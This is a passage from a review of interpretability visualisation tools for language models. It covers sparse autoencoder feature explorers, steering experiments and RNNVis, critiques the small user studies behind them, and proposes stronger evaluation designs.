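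Yan and colleagues use the graph to catch errors in the UMAP projection. Three features for music albums shared a node, and two of them were nearest neighbours in the full space, but UMAP placed them apart. They also compared layers and found that features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the early layers and separated in the deeper ones. However, each layer has its own autoencoder, so some of the change may come from differences in training.

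Another example shows how the descriptions and the vectors can complement each other. Searching for "fox" in different layers kept returning a feature for Fox News, because the search matched the word in the description regardless of its meaning. But the feature's nearest neighbour by vector was one for "wolf", which suggests that the Fox News feature may also respond to the animal. Reading the texts that activate it would show whether it does, and the tool links to them on Neuronpedia.

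### SAEfarer: features behind a classifier's errors

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the model's behaviour to choose which features to examine. They studied a version of BERT that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Their autoencoder turns each vector of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, with exactly eight active for each token.

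For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles in which the feature is active on at least one token and counts them in a confusion matrix, a table of the model's predictions against the true labels. The user chooses a prediction and a true label, and the tool ranks the features by the percentage of their articles in that cell. For example, choosing the prediction "Business" and the true label "Sci/Tech" ranks features by how often their articles are science or technology stories that the model mistook for business news.

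| Feature | Articles that activate it | Sci/Tech mistaken for Business | Percentage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of video games | 10 | 3 | 30% | 1 |
| Profits of software firms | 200 | 24 | 12% | 2 |
| Company names | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 3 |
| *All articles* | *10,000* | *200* | *2%* | – |

The feature for game prices ranks first, but this is based on only three articles. If each of the 6,144 features were active in ten randomly chosen articles, about five features would have at least three errors of this kind. The feature for software profits is more convincing because its 200 articles have six times the usual error rate. Company names rank last, although they appear in half of all the errors. Users therefore need the activation rate, which SAEfarer shows in the same table. For a single feature, SAEfarer also colours the confusion matrix by the difference from the whole dataset,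 a baseline that Berger's charts lack.

The user can replace either label with "Any" or "Different". For example, choosing "Any" as the prediction and "Different" as the true label ranks features by their overall error rate. The features found included one for hostages, one for Nintendo consoles and one for the first number in a sports score.

SAEfarer shows no machine-written descriptions, so users judge each feature from its examples, which include weak activations as well as strong ones. One feature's strongest activations were all about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones included a Venus probe, the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, and someone who had "shuttled" between places. The rankings depend only on whether a feature is active, so weak and strong activations count equally. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest giving strong activations more weight.

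A high rank shows only that a feature and an error occur together. The model may mistake articles about software profits for business news because of the profit feature, or because of another feature that is usually active in the same articles.

### What happened to the older views?

Berger's display has no single successor. Different tools have taken over parts of its work.

| Berger's view | Closest counterpart | What is missing |
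|---|---|---|
| Membership | Lists of the features active on a chosen text or token (Neuronpedia, ConceptViz) | How all of a word's occurrences divide among features |
| Span | Marks under the tokens of an example that show where a feature is active | Counts of short and long phrases |
| Co-occurrence | Graphs of features that are active in the same sentence | Order and spacing |
| Sentence | Example texts, in all of these tools | The complete set of sentences behind a count |

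Recent tools have kept the sentence view more than any other part of Berger's design. Every tool here shows or links to the texts that activate a feature, usually starting with the strongest activations, whereas Berger's view lists all the sentences that match a selection.

A program could easily revive the membership view by calculating the share of a word's occurrences on which each feature is active. If "handle" occurs ten times, a noun feature might be active on six, a feature for tools on five and a verb feature on four. These shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 add up to 1.5 because the features overlap. None of the four designs includes such a chart, so none directly shows whether a model distinguishes the noun "handle" from the verb.

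Co-occurrence is the earlier idea that recent tools have most often taken up in part. In ConceptViz, a user who selects the tokens "Superman" and "Batman" sees other features that respond to them. In one case, this led from a general superhero feature to one that responded to entertainment franchises, including Harry Potter, but not to Hercules. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a web application that groups features into families, with arrows from general concepts to specific ones and a number from 0 to 1 showing how often parent and child occur together. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* removes features outside a textbook's subject before drawing its graphs, then uses the graphs to find concepts that connect chapters.

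*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) summarises all such pairs in a co-activation matrix. To fill a cell, the program multiplies two features' activations on each input and adds up the products. In the table of four tokens, only "Cathedral" activates both the buildings and names features, so their cell is 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44.

Unlike Berger's grid, none of these tools preserves the order of words. Size is an obstacle, since a grid for 16,384 features would have about 268 million cells, compared with 2,500 for Berger's 50 clusters. A complete grid is therefore impractical, but a grid for twenty features that a user has already selected would be feasible. There seems to be demand for this, since participants in Kerrigan and colleagues' study asked for ways to explore features that are active together.

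Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, also criticize most analyses for neglecting co-occurrence. For each feature, they draw a graph linking the words that appear near each other around its strong activations, then group features with similar graphs. The simpler method of comparing word counts gave purer groups (0.854 against 0.760), so the graphs are best used as a supplement.

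### Steering: a test of cause

Steering tests the effect of a feature by changing it while the model is writing, which Berger's display cannot do with a cluster. ConceptViz adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden representation:

new vector = old vector + strength × feature's direction

Jørgensen and Hansen instead set the feature to a chosen value. In the four-feature example, "Cathedral" has the vector (2, 1) and the rebuilt vector (1.8, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.2). Setting the name feature to 3 changes the rebuilt vector to (1.8, 3). Adding the error back gives (2, 3.2), which then passes through the rest of the model. Without the error, the output could change just because the autoencoder's copy is imperfect.

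The ConceptViz user steered feature 983 while the model completed a sentence about entering an exceptionally beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced text full of plants. Without steering, the model still wrote about the garden but mentioned fewer plants, and suppressing the feature shifted the text towards surroundings and emotions. This supports the botanical meaning, though a prompt about a garden makes plants likely anyway. A prompt about car manufacturing would be a better test. If strengthening the feature still produced flowers, the botanical association would be strong, but if it produced assembly lines, the feature would be mostly about the word "plant".

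Jørgensen and Hansen ran a much larger test. They labelled features of a larger Gemma 2 model by comparing each feature's activity with the tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. Then they used each feature to steer the model's answers to 20 instructions. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero.

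On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a standard method of retraining a model with a small number of extra weights. Plain prompting did better. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia descriptions did much worse, matching earlier results from the AxBench benchmark.

Better labels explain only part of this gap. Features selected by the new method steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the method was also picking features that are easier to steer with. The result is still a reason to be cautious about maps built on those descriptions. A feature may fail to produce the described concept because the description is wrong or because the feature has little influence on the output.

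In the same test, leaving out the labelling step that screened features for their effect on the output made only a modest difference. This suggests that features people can identify from their activity alone often have the expected effect.

Successful steering does not prove that the model normally uses the feature. These experiments can set a feature's strength far outside its usual range, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes three claims about a sentiment feature: that it predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, and that the model uses it to decide sentiment. SAEfarer's rankings address the first claim, and ConceptViz's steering addresses the second. To test the third for the news classifier, a researcher could switch off the feature for software profits in the misclassified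 articles and count how many predictions change from Business to Sci/Tech. Switching off other features of similar strength in the same articles would show how many predictions change after any disturbance of that size.

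## What have the user studies tested?

The user studies of RNNVis, Berger's system, LayerFlow, ConceptViz and SAEfarer had 28 participants in total. The studies mostly recorded what participants noticed and whether they liked the tool. None compared a display with another tool, and only Ming and colleagues, who built RNNVis, asked participants a question and reported how many answered it correctly.

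| Display | Participants | Task | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNNVis (Ming and colleagues) | 2 machine learning researchers, 2 graduate students | Guess which of two networks is better | All four right |
| Berger's system | 3 graduate students in computer science | Explore freely | Insights, comments |
| *LayerFlow* | 1 computational linguist, 3 visual analytics experts | Linguist: explore three words. Others: interviews | Case studies, comments |
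| ConceptViz (Li and colleagues) | 12 computer science students | Find a feature for "negative emotions", then explore | Mean ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
| SAEfarer (Kerrigan and colleagues) | 5 doctoral students | Explore a news classifier | Comments, mean usability score of 79 out of 100 |

Marcílio-Jr and Eler support Concept Explorer with worked examples instead of a user study, and Yan and colleagues do the same for SAE Semantic Explorer. These examples show that a tool can reveal a pattern, but they are not evidence that anyone other than the tool's designers would find it.

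### Guessing the better network

The four people who tried RNNVis first took a guided tour and saw a presentation of one case study. Each then explored the two restaurant-review networks, one trained before the data were balanced and the other after, and correctly guessed which performed better.

Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The interviewees also gave a sensible reason for their choice, saying that the better network captured more of the obviously negative words.

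A bigger weakness is the choice of networks. Ming and colleagues reused the pair from their own case study, where missing negative words had already revealed which network was weaker. All four interviewees may have relied on that clue, which might not exist in another pair. A fairer test would use several pairs, including some in which the more accurate network had the less convincing word clouds. Test-set accuracy would also have ranked the two networks without any display, so the correct guesses are weak evidence that anyone needs RNNVis to rank networks.

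The two experts in RNNVis's case studies co-wrote the paper, so the interviews are its only evidence about how other people use the tool.

### Exploring without a set task

Berger's three participants had some experience with visual interfaces. They explored the display freely and answered questions about what insights they had found and whether the interface was easy to use. Berger describes the patterns they noticed but does not report how many insights each person had or how long they took. The participants found the design rather complex. One participant needed some time to understand it and could then move among the views. Another sometimes found it so overwhelming that it was hard to discover anything.

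Free exploration suits a tool for finding unexpected patterns, since people given a set task would already know what to look for. But computer science students are likely to recognise mainly familiar categories such as nouns and dates, which a probe could already test for. A linguist might notice a pattern that nobody has labelled. Berger planned to get feedback from linguists and language-processing experts next.

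The linguist in the *LayerFlow* study had a ten-minute briefing, then controlled the tool remotely during a video call while thinking aloud. The observations became the case studies of "strike", "cell" and "post". The linguist knew enough to suspect a misleading picture and check it against other views, which makes the study more realistic than most. But the linguist was the only participant, and the paper attributes the insights to "collaborative efforts", so it is unclear how much the linguist would have found alone.

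The three visual analytics experts compared ways of connecting the layers, and all preferred broad bands to simple lines. Their preference may not match how accurately people read the two designs. A short test could have counted how often the experts correctly identified the words that changed cluster with each design.

### Ratings and usability scores

Li and colleagues ran the largest of the five studies. Their participants had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. Each session had four 20-minute phases: training, a guided task, free exploration, and a questionnaire with an interview.

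In the guided task, participants looked for the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions", out of about 426,000 features in 26 layers. Li and colleagues do not report how many people succeeded, how long they took or whether they chose the same feature, although the researchers had asked for consent to record what participants did and found. In the free exploration, participants tried to discover and validate at least one meaningful feature, and the paper gives no success rate for that either.

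The questionnaire had ten statements, such as "It is easy to learn the system", which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 120 answers, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree", and four were neutral. The students clearly liked ConceptViz, but their ratings are too uniform to help much in deciding which parts work best. The gap between the lowest mean (4.33, for ease of learning) and the highest (4.67) amounts to four people choosing "strongly agree" instead of "agree". Participants may also have given higher ratings out of politeness, since they had just spent an hour with the people who built the tool.

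Kerrigan and colleagues met each of their five participants on a two-hour video call. All five studied the interpretability or explainability of machine learning models and knew about sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial, the participants answered practice questions that checked whether they could read the charts, then spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues then interviewed them and grouped their comments into themes.

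Participants also completed the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The five scores were 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75. Their average of 79 counts as "Good", with a 95% confidence interval from about 70 to 88. This is decent evidence that specialists find SAEfarer easy enough to use, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether they understood the classifier better afterwards.

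### Two studies that tested understanding

Some researchers have tested what people learn from interpretability tools, though not from displays of clusters. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) studied a web application that combines charts of a model's internals with explanations written by another model. One page shows a graph of learned features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Eighteen computer science undergraduates rated three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

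Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that ELIA lowered the barriers to understanding. Their data cannot establish this, because the questions were so easy that the scores had almost no room to differ. With 18 people, a correlation also has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and theirs was 0.30. And because everyone saw the written explanations, the study can't show how well students would have done with the charts alone.

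Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared *PatchLens* with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how GPT-2 works. PatchLens shows a grid of the tokens closest to each layer's hidden representations, much like InTraVisTo. Users can drag a cell from one prompt onto another and see how the model's output changes. They randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to one of the two tools. Afterwards, participants took a 13-question test and rated their own understanding.

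| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The knowledge result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so PatchLens could be considerably worse or very slightly better. The test also covered only what both tools could teach, so it left out PatchLens's main addition, the ability to change a hidden representation and watch the effect.

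The difference in prompts is much clearer, although the tools' designs partly explain it. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with one already loaded. Still, the PatchLens tutorial supplied 18 prompts, so users who wrote their own did not have to.

The self-ratings are the most relevant result for judging studies like ConceptViz's. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, even though they answered fewer questions correctly. Neither difference is statistically clear, but nothing in the ratings suggested that one group might have learned less. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (the correlations were 0.44 and 0.52). Self-ratings may therefore be much more useful for comparing people who used the same tool than for comparing tools.

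Lincroft and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that shows why studies need a control group. It compared interactive lessons on four topics with static versions of the same material and with no lesson. The interactive lessons improved understanding of three topics. On the fourth, language models, scores fell in every group, including the one with no lesson. Without that group, the researchers might have blamed the lesson for the fall.

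### What participants asked for

The most common complaint is that the displays are hard to understand at first. One of the machine learning researchers who tried RNNVis initially mistook the memory chips, which are clusters of units, for layers of the network. ELIA's main graph overwhelmed many of its users, who often relied on the person running the session for help. In a workshop before Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens, 10 of 13 philosophy students said they were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, the type of chart used in Berger's span view.

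Experience seems to make a large difference. Nine philosophy students gave an early version of PatchLens an average usability score of 51.9, compared with the usual benchmark of 68 and SAEfarer's 79. SAEfarer's participants already knew what a sparse autoencoder was, although the tools also differ. But specialists don't all want the same thing. The linguist who used *LayerFlow* suggested starting with every visual component switched on and letting users remove the ones they didn't need. That might suit someone who studies embeddings professionally, but it would probably have made things worse for Berger's overwhelmed participant.

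Users also want to see whole texts. SAEfarer shows only a few tokens around the point where a feature is most active, and its participants often asked for the complete article. Some had found features with high error rates where the model's mistakes looked reasonable, but they couldn't tell from the snippet alone whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. If a user copies a snippet into SAEfarer's test box, the activations may also change because the rest of the article is missing. Berger's sentence view mostly avoids this problem because it shows the whole sentence.

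Users also often ask for ways to study several features together. Most participants in the SAEfarer study wanted to see every feature that is active on a given text. One wanted to find features that are often active together, and another wanted to find groups of such features that correlate with the model's errors. Three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them.

Finally, people want to connect what they see to what the model does. One RNNVis interviewee asked to see the network's predictions beside its response to each word. In the PatchLens workshop, a student called reading the layers "only a partial view", and several students independently described an experiment that would change a representation to test whether the model uses it. ConceptViz lets users run this kind of experiment in its steering view, which one participant called the best-designed part of the system.

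### Why small studies can be reasonable

People who understand both language and neural networks are rare, and watching a few of them closely can reveal problems that a large survey would miss. A questionnaire would probably not have uncovered the confusion between memory chips and layers. Small samples are good at catching common problems. If a design confuses 30% of users, a study with five participants has an 83% chance of including at least one person it confuses (1 − 0.7⁵), and a study with three has a 66% chance. If a problem affects 5% of users, five participants give only a 23% chance.

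Exploratory tools are also hard to test with fixed tasks. *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (Saraiya, North and Duca, 2005) argues that tasks with definite answers have to be so simple that they poorly represent real analysis. For example, answers to "Which cluster contains the most dates?" are easy to mark, but someone who answers correctly may still never discover anything unexpected.

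These are good reasons to begin with small studies, but not to stop there. The five studies measured satisfaction and recorded some insights. They did not systematically check whether the insights were true or whether a simpler tool would have produced them, and they did not follow participants to see whether any finding changed their later work. The closest thing to a practical benefit is the improved review classifier in RNNVis's case study, but the person using the tool there was a co-author, not an interviewee.

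### Counting insights and checking them

Saraiya and colleagues developed a way to measure exploration without set tasks. They define an insight as a single observation about the data. Researchers record participants thinking aloud, then list each insight and when it occurred. An expert in the subject rates each insight's value from 1, for trivial observations, to 5, for those that create or test a hypothesis. Two experts together judge whether each insight is correct.

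Here is how the method might score an invented session with Berger's display.

| Insight | Minute | Value | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This cluster contains dates" | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| "'Master' moves to another cluster when it comes before a noun" | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| "Prepositions attract nouns even ten phrases away" | 18 | 4 | No, the count is what chance would produce |

Researchers who only asked for insights, as in Berger's study, would list all three. With this method, the participant gets credit for two correct insights with a total value of 6, and the researchers learn that the co-occurrence view misled someone.

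Saraiya and colleagues tried the method on five tools for analysing gene activity, with 30 participants who had at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field. The results varied with the data. People using one tool, HCE, gained the most valuable insights from a dataset about viruses but did badly on two others. A study with one dataset, such as Berger's, which used a book about cathedrals, could therefore make a display look much better or worse than it is. Two people using HCE also reported incorrect insights, perhaps because they read the colour scale backwards or misunderstood how the tool had reordered the data. Nobody using the other four tools reported any.

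Participants also estimated how much of the possible insight they had gained so far. With two of the tools, these estimates kept rising after participants stopped finding new insights. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that people were becoming more confident in what they had already found. That confidence may be justified, but the rising estimates are another reason not to measure discovery by how much people feel they have learned.

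Data whose true patterns are known provide a stronger check than expert judgement. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people artificial datasets of this kind. More than 60% of the insights people reported were false. Each additional chart they looked at gave them another chance to mistake a coincidence for a real pattern.

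The rate depends heavily on the task. Sarma et al. (2024), in *Odds and insights*, contrast this result with a study that set specific tasks, where the error rate was about 20%. Berger's display is explored freely, which is closer to the first situation. Its users can read the sentences behind a count, which should expose some false patterns, but no one has measured how many. Sarma et al. also found that certain ways of showing uncertainty reduced false discoveries, although people still did worse than a standard statistical correction. Adding expected counts to the co-occurrence view might help similarly.

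### How to test a cluster display properly

A stronger study could plant patterns in a real book. Suppose the book uses "handle" 30 times, always as a noun. Before computing BERT's vectors, the researchers could add 30 sentences in the same style that use it as a verb. If the two uses fall in different clusters, the membership view should show the word split evenly between them. For the co-occurrence view, they could add sentences like "On Sunday the Bishop preached", which put a title two phrases after a date. They would first need to check that each planted pattern is visible in the counts, because otherwise a participant might be blamed for missing a pattern that BERT or k-means had failed to capture.

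Real text also contains patterns that nobody planted, so the researchers would need a way to check insights that match no planted pattern. They could keep the first book's cluster centres and see whether each pattern appears again in a second book. Suppose they plant ten patterns and a participant reports twelve, six of them planted. Of the other six, four recur in the second book and two do not. The participant has found 60% of the planted patterns, and about 17% of the reported insights (2 of 12) have failed the check. An insight that fails may still be true of the first book, which may be unusual, but it should not count as a general fact about BERT. The researchers could instead use a statistical correction covering every comparison a person made, which Zgraggen and colleagues found could work about as well as a separate validation dataset.

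Some sessions should use shuffled labels, which keep each cluster the same size but assign words to clusters at random. Participants would not know which version they had. If they reported eight patterns with the real clusters and six with the shuffled ones, most of the patterns in the real clusters could be accidental. This is a serious possibility, because annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a pattern about a third of the times they looked at random sentences.

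Studies should also compare Berger's display with simpler tools. One good baseline is a concordance, which lists every occurrence of a word with the text around it and uses no information from BERT. If people using a concordance found the same nouns, dates and religious words, those insights would be about the book or about English, and the display would have added little. Another baseline is a plain list of each cluster's words with example sentences. Comparing the display with this list would test whether the charts help, since both use the same clusters.

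The participants should be linguists, who can recognise a subtle pattern and are most likely to use the tool for research. Recruiting enough of them would be difficult. With 61 people, Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.2 questions out of 13. Detecting a difference of 1.1 would take about four times as many people, or roughly 244. A study of linguists would therefore do better to have each person use both tools on different books, with half starting on each tool. This design removes most of the variation between people and could make a sample of 20 or 30 useful.

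One session is still too short to show whether a display is worth learning. Saraiya, North and colleagues (2006) noted in *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics* that short studies miss long-term use, so they followed the analysis of a biological dataset from the raw data onwards. Researchers could similarly let a few linguists use a cluster display on their own texts for several months, then count how many of its patterns led to an experiment or a published result. This would also give people like Berger's overwhelmed participant time to get past the initial difficulty or give up on the tool.
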